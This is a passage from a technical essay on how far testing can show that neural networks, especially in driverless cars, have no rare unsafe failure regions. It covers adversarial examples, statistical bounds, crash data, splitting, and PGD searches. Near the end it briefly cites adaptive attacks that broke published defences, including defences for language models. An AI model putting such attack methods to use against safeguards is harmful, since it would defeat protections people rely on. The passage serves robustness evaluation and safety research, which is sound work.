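For noise of 0.1 and an error rate of one in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −4.75, so the boundary is 0.475 away. The noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. Random tests therefore move the image almost twelve times the distance to the nearest error, and 999,999 out of a million noisy images still get the right label.

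The table gives the distance for other error rates, with the same noise and 3,072 inputs. The last column spreads that distance over all the inputs and gives the change per input on the 255-step pixel scale.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.233 | 1.1 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.309 | 1.4 steps |
| 1 in a million | 0.475 | 2.2 steps |
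| 1 in a billion | 0.600 | 2.8 steps |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.703 | 3.2 steps |

The noise, by comparison, changes each value by about 25 steps. Reducing the error rate on noisy images from one in a hundred to one in a trillion only triples the distance to the boundary. A network could therefore classify almost all noisy images correctly and still fail after a change too small to see.

The misclassified region in this example starts near the original input and includes everything on the far side of the boundary, so it is enormous. Tests seldom land in it only because noise seldom points toward it. If the wrong label is dangerous, the region still counts as an unsafe pocket despite its size, because a pocket is defined by how seldom tests land in it.

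Real networks roughly fit this picture. For a range of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies of each test image were misclassified. For most images, the nearest error found by a gradient-based search was about as far away as it would be if the boundary were flat. These measurements are for an error rate of 1%, though, and the boundary may not be flat enough for the formula to work at one in a million.

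One photograph of a panda roughly fits the formula for one wrong label but may not for another. With noise of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at that label found an error at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would lie beyond it. So either the boundary bends away from the image, or the network mislabels far more of the noisy copies than the 0.1% it labels "miniature poodle".

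Even without an attacker, a change as ordinary as JPEG compression can push an image across a nearby boundary. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with noise, and it classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly. On the publicly released version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files, its accuracy was only 10%. People can hardly tell the two versions apart. In one example, the label changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

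### Scattering the errors would bring them closer

One might hope that errors in tiny separate pockets would be harder to reach than errors behind one large boundary. For noisy images, the opposite is true. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that Ford and colleagues apply to classifiers, covers error regions of any shape. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within

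$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. This is the same expression as before, because a flat boundary is the best case. Any other arrangement of errors with the same total probability brings the median noisy copy at least as close to one.

With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of one in a million, half the noisy copies are within 0.475 of an error, whatever the network's internal structure. For the median distance to reach 1, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-23}$. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks and found that it was already close to the theorem's limit. Changing the shape of the boundary could therefore increase the median distance from noisy images to errors only slightly, unless the networks also made fewer errors in noise.

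The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image at the centre, which can be further from any error. Extending it to ordinary photographs requires knowing how they are distributed, which nobody knows exactly. Gilmer and colleagues, among others, proved similar limits in 2018 for simple artificial distributions. According to Li and colleagues, another proof, by Shafahi and colleagues, assumes that the classifier has no "don't know" class and that the data are not too concentrated. None of these arguments depends on whether the network is linear. We may also learn little from them about present networks because, as Ford and colleagues note, a classifier can be far more fragile than such a limit requires.

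### How far the misclassified regions extend

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) investigated whether adversarial examples are isolated points, thin pockets or parts of large regions. They used a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. For each, they made 125 adversarial images with a search like the 2013 one. They then added random noise to each image 100 times at each of several strengths, and recorded whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

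Getting out of the misclassified region completely took considerably stronger noise than the change that had led into it, especially for OverFeat. The regions around the original, correctly classified images were even more stable. Results varied a lot from image to image, and with OverFeat, usually either every noisy copy of an image kept its label or every copy lost it.

This rules out the pocket being a small ball. If the misclassified region were a ball whose radius was the length of the adversarial change, adding longer noise would almost always move the input outside it. The region must extend well beyond that radius in most directions.

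But the region could still be thin in a few directions. OverFeat has 146,523 inputs, so noise as long as the adversarial change moves the image by only about 1/383 of that length in any one direction. If a misclassified layer were flat, very wide and only 2% as thick as the adversarial change is long, an image in its middle would keep its wrong label in all but about one in 8,000 noisy copies. In the noise test, the region would look large and stable, although a small step in the right direction leads out of it.

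To measure a pocket's thickness, you have to move along the adversarial direction. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for an MNIST image of a 4 by varying the size of the gradient-sign step. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes, and the scores changed almost linearly over long stretches. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples occur in contiguous regions, "not in fine pockets". The test covered only one image along one line, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the 2013 transfer experiments, in which enlarging the changes did not restore the correct labels.

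Narrower structures exist, such as the short stretch of "strong left" advice in the ACAS Xu aircraft network. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed many more lines and found similar bands elsewhere. They also found an area behind the aircraft where the network can advise turning weakly left, towards an intruder on the left. The network receives a few numbers, such as distance and angle, instead of an image, so it avoids many of the geometric effects of thousands of dimensions, and a narrow band can take up a noticeable share of the input space.

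Li and colleagues suspect that image classifiers have narrow regions too. Networks tend to join all the images of a class into one connected region. A training image that looks more like another class may force the network to build a thin bridge to it, with errors on and around the bridge. To test this, they trained ten shallow classifiers on CIFAR-10 and removed the training images that all ten always misclassified. A deeper network trained on the rest was more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on ordinary images. This is consistent with the bridge explanation, but nobody located a bridge.

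### What non-linearity does explain

A wrong region with correct labels on every side requires non-linearity, because a flat boundary cannot enclose a region. The hand-built network shows that a few ReLUs can create such a region, and the ACAS Xu results show that trained networks can have comparable bands. For image classifiers, most measurements suggest that the wrong regions are broad and begin very close to ordinary images. Non-linearity probably shapes the edges of these regions and may bring some of them closer to those images, as the extra linear regions along adversarial directions suggest. It does not explain why linear classifiers fail at similar distances, or why different networks make the same mistakes.

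Non-linearity is also part of any remedy. A linear classifier cannot give constant scores around each training image and different scores to different images, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. Goodfellow and colleagues used this ability by training a maxout network on both adversarial and ordinary examples, which cut its error rate under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, because random changes seldom point in a harmful direction. The same ability may also explain the low region counts in robustly trained networks, because the scores can be almost flat near each image and bend further away.

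Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small input changes better than a normal network but did no better in random noise. Its non-linear boundary made this possible. With a single flat boundary, moving the nearest errors farther away would also have made errors in noise rarer.

Some strongly non-linear models are less confident in their mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A vehicle could treat such low confidence as a warning. But these units generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried had high error rates even on their training images.

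Random noise tests can miss a flat, unbounded unsafe region just as easily as many tiny ones, if the noise has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the large region and the same chance of landing in any of the tiny ones together. Replacing a network with a more linear one, or showing that its pockets are large, would therefore not remove the danger.

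## How much can passed tests prove?

A network that passes every test may have no unsafe regions, or it may fail too rarely for the tests to have caught it. Statistics can at least limit how often it fails. Suppose that the network fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it will meet in use, and that engineers draw $n$ test inputs from the same distribution, each independently of the others. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability

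$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If the failure rate $p$ is $3/n$, the chance that all $n$ tests pass is about 5%. If the failure rate is higher, the chance is less than 5%. Statisticians therefore say that $n$ passes give 95% confidence in a failure rate below $3/n$, and they call this the rule of three.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this means that a system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a system which has passed has a rate below $3/n$ need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the system's safety was before the test.

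The upper bound on the error rate rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure during the test and $6.3/n$ after two. The traffic-sign network that made about eight mistakes on 7,842 test images has a measured error rate of 0.10%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 0.18%.

### Eighty-three hours of video

If a network reads three million camera frames without a mistake, the test bounds its error rate at one in a million. A camera that takes 10 frames a second takes a million frames in about 28 hours, so the network could still misread one frame in every 28 hours of driving.

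The calculation treats each frame as an independent test, but the frames are not independent. At 30 mph a car moves only 1.3 metres between frames, and a network that reads a sign correctly in one frame will usually read it correctly in the next. If only one frame in 100 shows the network anything new, the three million frames count as 30,000 tests, and the bound loosens to one bad scene in 10,000. Each scene lasts ten seconds, so this is again one bad scene in 28 hours. The result is the same because the frames still come from 83 hours of driving, a third of which is 28 hours, so a faster camera would not improve it.

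Even ten seconds of driving may be too short to count as an independent test. If the 83 hours consist of 20 drives in one city, a fault that depends on the weather has had at most 20 independent chances to appear, so by the rule of three it could still occur on 15% of drives. If the weather was the same all week, the fault had only one chance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses what testers can conclude when results may depend on each other. In its examples, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

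### A billion hours

Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target excludes software faults, but they do not consider it unreasonable for software. If a system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, confirming that a system meets the target takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

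Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter case, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one. If the software reads 10 inputs a second, it processes 360,000 inputs per flight, so to meet this target it can fail on no more than one input in 360 trillion.

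Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of these faults alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

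Redundancy can make failures rarer, but Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm by testing that redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about once in ten billion hours, provided that their failures are independent. But if two programs really failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of tests would most likely show no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Neural networks have the same problem. Adversarial examples computed for one of twelve separately trained networks also fooled the average of all twelve, so we can't just multiply the failure probabilities of two networks.

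### The same software on the same roads

The rule of three applies only to the version of the software that engineers tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that test evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version that the claim covers. That requirement is hard to meet when a developer updates a car's software several times a year. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix from testing is to run the new version for a long time. A retrained network is a difficult case because training can change nearly all of its weights at once, which may remove one unsafe region and create another.

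The test inputs must also come from the conditions of use. If 2% of a car's driving will be in snow and none of the tests were, the network could pass any number of tests and still fail in all of that 2%. Engineers can reduce this mismatch by restricting the operational design domain to conditions they have tested, but a description such as "dry roads in daylight" covers a huge number of images with very different probabilities.

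### What driverless miles now support

Traffic in the United States kills roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that such demonstrations would take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the required distance without a fatality, while 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

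Stronger claims require longer test distances. To show that a car is safer than human drivers, and not just about as safe, testers usually need enough crashes to compare two rates. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, demonstrating an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. Human drivers would have had ten fatal accidents over that distance.

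Driverless fleets have since become large enough for some of these comparisons. On its public safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

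At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they were in about three. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

The results for single cities show how much the mileage matters. Waymo reports no such crashes in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 1.9 in Atlanta, 3.6 in Austin and 10 in Los Angeles. A fleet as risky as human drivers would have a clean record 15% of the time in Atlanta and 3% of the time in Austin, but only about once in 23,000 times in Los Angeles. A clean record is therefore weak evidence in Atlanta, but strong evidence in Los Angeles, that the cars are safer than human drivers.

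These figures support the claim that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets where it operates. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to make a statistical claim about deaths alone. Its comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison can err in either direction, because police never hear of many human crashes and the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for the time of day.

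The data and analysis are Waymo's own, although it publishes the crash lists and its methods have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made a separate estimate from about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate only for Waymo, because mileage figures for the other companies were not available.

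Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software releases. This is reasonable for estimating whether the service has made roads safer so far, but it doesn't test the next release. Waymo assesses new releases separately, using its own release criteria and a safety case.

Even Waymo's fleet has driven for far less than a billion hours. At an average speed of 20 mph, its 271 million miles took about 14 million hours. At its current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it would need nearly 300 years to reach three billion hours. Crash counts also measure how whole cars perform in traffic, so they can miss a network's errors. A network could misread a frame every day without causing a crash, if the next frame corrects the mistake or the misread object is not in the car's way. A car can therefore have a low crash rate even if its network has many unsafe pockets.

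### Adding earlier evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as results from an earlier version, from simulation or from similar products. Bayesian statistics lets them include this evidence in a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which they then update with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what happens without any useful earlier evidence. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

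$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. A tester who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but can run the system for only a thousand would essentially have to believe before the test that the system had that chance.

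The starting distribution can decide the result, and nobody can justify a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

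For a simple version, suppose that the engineers want to show a failure rate below $b$, and that before the test they have confidence $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than $b/10$. In the worst case that fits this belief, a good system has a rate of exactly $b/10$ and a bad one has a rate just above $b$, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. After $n$ passes, the confidence in the claim is

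$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-0.9\,bn}}.$$

An engineer who starts out 50% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million needs 3.3 million passed tests to reach 95% confidence, slightly more than under the rule of three. One who starts at 80% needs 1.7 million, and one who starts at 90% needs about 830,000. Earlier evidence that justifies these higher starting points therefore cuts the testing by a factor of two or four, which helps a lot if the required testing is close to feasible, but not if it would take a billion hours. An engineer who starts at 95% needs no tests, so the argument rests entirely on the earlier evidence.

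*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two methods meant to make that evidence easier to justify. The first carries confidence over from one software version to the next, assuming that the change was an improvement. In the second, called "confidence bootstrapping", a company starts with a small deployment to limit the risk and expands as failure-free operation accumulates. The assumption of improvement is weak for a neural network, because higher average accuracy after retraining does not show that the new version is at least as good on every input.

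### When finite tests become a proof

Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming continuity when validating software, because software fails from specific combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A neural network's scores, however, do change continuously, and a limit on the slope of the margin extends each test result to a whole neighbourhood of the tested input.

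Suppose the margin is 1 at a tested input and the margin's slope is at most 2,000 everywhere, as in the hand-built network. Then the margin stays above zero at every input less than $1/2000$, or 0.0005, away. Two such tests less than 0.001 apart cover everything between them, so about 1,000 evenly spaced tests, all with a margin of 1, prove that a network with one input between 0 and 1 makes no mistakes. The pocket in the hand-built network is 0.001 wide, so at least one of these tests would land inside it.

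If the slope limit refers to the largest change to any single input, each test covers a small cube in the space of $d$ inputs, and covering the whole space takes about $1000^d$ tests. That is a million tests for two inputs and $10^{15}$ for five, and the latter would take 32 years at a million tests a second. The stop-sign image has 3,072 numbers, so it would need $10^{9216}$ tests, far more than it would take to test every one of the roughly $10^{7398}$ images of that size that a computer can store.

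Even a lower slope limit leaves too many tests to run. A limit of 4 requires about two tests per dimension, or $2^{3072}$ tests in all. Smaller margins require even more, because a test with a margin of 0.01 covers only a hundredth of the distance in each dimension.

The slope limit also can't come from the tests. The hand-built network has a slope of zero everywhere outside the interval from 0.500 to 0.502, so a tester who measured the slope at a few hundred random inputs would probably conclude that the function is flat and that one test is enough. A trustworthy limit has to come from an analysis of the weights. The limit of about 790,000 for AlexNet came from such an analysis, and it is so high that each test would cover almost none of the input space.

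Dense tests are practical if they vary the input along only one or two dimensions. Ghalan and colleagues did this for fog, night and low sun in a driving simulator. They blended a clear image with a degraded one from the same camera position, at disturbance strengths from 0 to 1, and calculated how far each blend would shift a small network's steering. In low sun, the average shift along one road was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength, but 1.87 times the tolerance at 60% strength. Testing only clear and full-strength images would have missed this peak, but testing ten evenly spaced strengths would have caught it.

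It is unclear how well this calculation predicts driving. At full strength, the calculated shift was well within the tolerance, yet the same network left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues did not test driving at the intermediate strengths. The number of possible tests also grows quickly. If the strength can differ at each of the 133 camera positions on the road, ten strengths per position give $10^{133}$ combinations.

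### Looking where failures are likely

Plain random testing also requires many tests to estimate a rare failure probability. A tester needs about $100/p$ tests to estimate a probability $p$ with a standard error of 10% of $p$, or 100 million tests for a failure rate of one in a million.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing more tests from places where failures seem likely and correcting for the imbalance. In the hand-built network with one input, evenly distributed tests fail once in 1,000. Suppose a tester draws half of the tests from the whole range and the other half from between 0.50 and 0.51. This short interval now receives 50.5 times its normal share of tests, and about 5% of all tests fail. The tester counts each failure as $1/50.5$ of a failure, which brings the estimate back to one in 1,000. This method needs about a fiftieth as many tests for the same precision.

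However, the tester had to guess the right interval. If the extra tests had gone to the interval between 0.70 and 0.71, only the other half of the tests could have found the pocket, and the estimate would have needed twice as many tests as plain sampling. If every test had gone to that interval, the estimate would have stayed at zero no matter how many tests the tester ran.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed first analysing the network to find a region that contains every possible failure, along with many harmless inputs. Their method then uses importance sampling to estimate how much of that region is harmful. This removes the danger of searching in the wrong place, but for a large network the region may be so big that it hardly narrows the search.

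Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead used failures of weaker versions of the same system to choose where to test. A well-trained driving program crashes too rarely to provide much data, but versions saved earlier in training crash more often. The team trained a second network to predict which starting situations had made these versions fail, and concentrated tests of the final version there, with the same kind of correction. In simulated driving and with a simulated walking figure, this found failures in minutes to hours, where random tests would have taken days. The method works if the final version fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors, so it could miss an unsafe region that first appeared in the last stage of training.

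Feng and colleagues applied a similar idea to traffic in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then corrected the results for how rarely real drivers make them. They tested a real car on test tracks with virtual traffic around it, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving. At that rate, 300 million miles of driving would shrink to between 3,000 and 300,000. But these tests vary the behaviour of other vehicles, so they reveal little about small unsafe regions in image recognition unless the simulator also varies the images. Nobody knows which image variations to concentrate on.

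### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting needs no guess about where the failures are. It breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it on neural networks, typically with these settings:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate the margin at each.
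2. Keep the tenth of the inputs with the lowest margins, and make the highest margin among them the new threshold.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, and cancel any step that would raise its margin above the threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when at least a tenth of the inputs have a negative margin.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. If 30% of the inputs have a negative margin after six rounds, the estimated failure probability is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or three in ten million. No step involves an event rarer than one in ten. Estimating a failure probability of one in a trillion takes about twelve rounds and 120 million calculations of the margin, compared with 100 trillion plain random tests for about the same precision under ideal conditions.

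Webb and colleagues tried the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network had 500 safety properties, and a verifier showed that 172 of them were each violated by at least one input. Testing ten billion random inputs per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found a violation for all 172, usually in about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for random testing. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from random sampling.

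These experiments estimate the probability of failure for inputs drawn evenly from a stated range or perturbation ball. Estimating the probability of failure on a road would require a model of how often each image occurs there. The method would run forever on a network that never fails, so the program returns zero once the estimate drops below a set floor, which was about $10^{-109}$ in one experiment. A zero is therefore a statistical estimate, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples can still exist with a probability below the floor.

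A more serious problem arises when the margin gives no sign that a failure is near. Step 2 works because some inputs are closer to failure than others, but in the hand-built network, nearly every input has a margin of exactly 1. No tenth of the inputs has a lower margin than the rest, so the threshold stays at 1 and every input survives. The copies then move at random, which amounts to plain random testing. This would still work if each input were a single number, since about ten of the first 10,000 inputs would land in the pocket, but with 3,072 numbers per input, no realistic number of steps would reach it.

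A slope that leads the search away from the pocket is worse. The hand-built network with four inputs has a pocket with a probability of about four in 100 trillion. If we add $0.1\,x_1$ to its margin, the lowest margins outside the pocket are at $x_1 = 0$. The first round keeps inputs with $x_1$ below about 0.1, the second keeps those below 0.01, and so on, but the pocket lies near $x_1 = 0.501$. Unless a random step lands in the pocket, the estimate falls by a factor of ten per round until it drops below the floor, and the program returns zero.

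Trained image classifiers probably have few pockets this well hidden, because most of the wrong regions that researchers have measured are broad and the margin falls steadily on the way to them. But researchers have found those regions mainly by following the slope, so their measurements are biased towards regions that a slope leads to. Comparing splitting with random sampling doesn't settle whether such pockets are rare either, because the comparison is possible only for failures common enough for random tests to find. Webb and colleagues suggest using the gradient to make the random steps more efficient, but the gradient is zero on the flat part of the hand-built network, and following it downhill in the tilted version leads to $x_1 = 0$.

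## Why can guided search miss a pocket?

A guided search moves toward inputs with a smaller margin, so it can find errors that millions of random tests would miss. But it can reach an error only if the margin falls along the way and the search has enough steps to get there. When a search finds nothing, we can't tell from the result whether the network has no error nearby or has one that the search could not reach.

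### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard guided search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss for the correct class $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back into the perturbation ball if it has left it. Suppose that the ball around the 32 by 32 stop sign lets each of the 3,072 values change by up to 8 of the 255 pixel steps. The search then works like this:

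1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient, which takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Its signs show, for each value, whether the loss rises when the value goes up or when it goes down.
3. Move every value by 2 pixel steps in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 steps from the original, set it back to the 8-step limit. If it is below 0 or above 255, set it to 0 or 255.
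5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the step limit runs out.
6. If the label has not changed, go back to step 1 with a new random start.

The search uses random starts because ReLUs and other non-linear units give the loss many separate peaks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains that these starts are meant to keep the search from getting stuck on a low peak.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much a search's starting point affects its result. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball. The searches ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based searches would probably not find much worse errors than PGD does, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

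The rule of three gives a rough idea of how isolated such points would have to be. If none of 100,000 random starts leads to a much worse point, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 of all possible starts would. With 1,000 starts, the limit is 3 in 1,000. In this respect, guided search is a random test with a bigger target, because a start can land outside the pocket and still reach it if the slope leads there.

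### When the gradient is flat

In the hand-built network with one input, the target for guided search is hardly bigger than the pocket itself. The margin slopes only between 0.500 and 0.502, so a search that starts at 0.3, where the gradient is zero, never moves. Only 0.2% of random starts land on a slope, compared with the 0.1% of random tests that land in the pocket.

A search can miss the pocket even if it starts on the slope. From 0.5002, the slope rises towards 0.501, but a step of 0.01 jumps over the pocket to 0.5102, where the gradient is zero again. Steps of 0.0002 would reach the pocket in two moves.

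The more inputs a network has, the more guidance enlarges the target that a random start must hit. In the hand-built network with $d$ inputs, the sloping region is $2^d$ times as large as the pocket. For 3,072 inputs, it is about $10^{925}$ times as large, but it still fills less than $10^{-17000}$ of the input space. If someone ran PGD on this network from 100,000 random starts, every run would almost certainly end with exactly the same loss. The losses would be even more tightly clustered than those of Mądry and colleagues, although the network has a pocket.

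The gradient can also vanish when the margin is not flat. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change any label, but it raises a lead of 2 for the correct class to 200. Softmax then gives the other classes a confidence of about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that these networks commonly use. The computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too. PGD would then stop working, even though the network is as vulnerable as before. A search can avoid this problem by using the scores directly instead of the confidences.

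### When the slope leads somewhere else

Suppose the hand-built network's margin also had a wide dip between inputs 0 and 0.4, falling to 0.2 at its lowest point. About 40% of random starts would then end at the bottom of this dip, where the label is still correct. The search would stop at this local minimum because the margin rises in both directions, and it would miss the global minimum, which is in the pocket.

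To see how often this happens in a trained network, Carlini, Katz and colleagues calculated the true distance to the nearest error in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used the verifier Reluplex, which can either prove that a perturbation ball contains no error or find one. By trying larger and smaller balls, they determined the distance to within 0.001. This was slow, so they used a tiny MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and tested only ten digit images, each with nine possible wrong labels.

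For the ordinarily trained network, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. The guided search found errors at an average distance of 0.042, measured by the largest change to any pixel, while the nearest errors were at an average of 0.038. The search was usually close, but in many cases the nearest error needed 30% or 40% less distortion than the one the search found. If a safety requirement covered a ball with a radius between those two distances, the search would have missed an error inside it.

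In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest error and towards a more distant one. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the nearest error, the search found it. Moving the image in a random direction first did not help much, probably because random steps rarely point towards that error. The misses also came in groups. For one 9, the nearest errors needed 21% to 47% less distortion than those the search had found, depending on the wrong label.

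### Defences that only stopped the search

A defence that makes the gradient useless can look very successful. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. But an attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. Since rounding changes the image only a little, this gradient is roughly right, and the search works again.

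Many published defences failed in this way. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences, including PixelDefend, that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted for 2018. The original tests had mostly measured how well the defences disrupted a particular search, and the decision boundary was still close to the images.

After that, researchers were expected to design a search specifically for each new defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences whose developers had tried to do this, and got past all of them. A developer who wants a defence to work may not be the best person to look for its weak points.

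The adversarial training used by Mądry and colleagues has held up much better. They trained networks on the errors that PGD found, and reported 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues then checked the method on their tiny network with the verifier. Adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest error from 0.039 to 0.165 in the 35 cases where they had exact answers both with and without it. Because these distances are exact, the improvement does not depend on any search. However, in 7 of the 35 cases the nearest error was closer after the training.

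Many researchers now standardise their evaluations by using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs little tuning, alongside PGD with many restarts. This catches careless evaluations, but a fixed set cannot adapt to an unusual defence. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) described the same problem in language models. Adaptive attacks got past twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The 2026 search for traffic-sign patches had a similar weakness because it ignored the masks.

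### How much do strong searches miss?

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with an exact verifier on a much larger scale. For several networks trained to resist small changes, the verifier determined whether the ball around each of the 10,000 MNIST test images contains an error. In the table, the radius is the largest allowed change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The two columns after the ordinary test error give the share of test images for which PGD, and then the verifier, found an error in the ball. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly before any change.

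| Network | Radius | Test error | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
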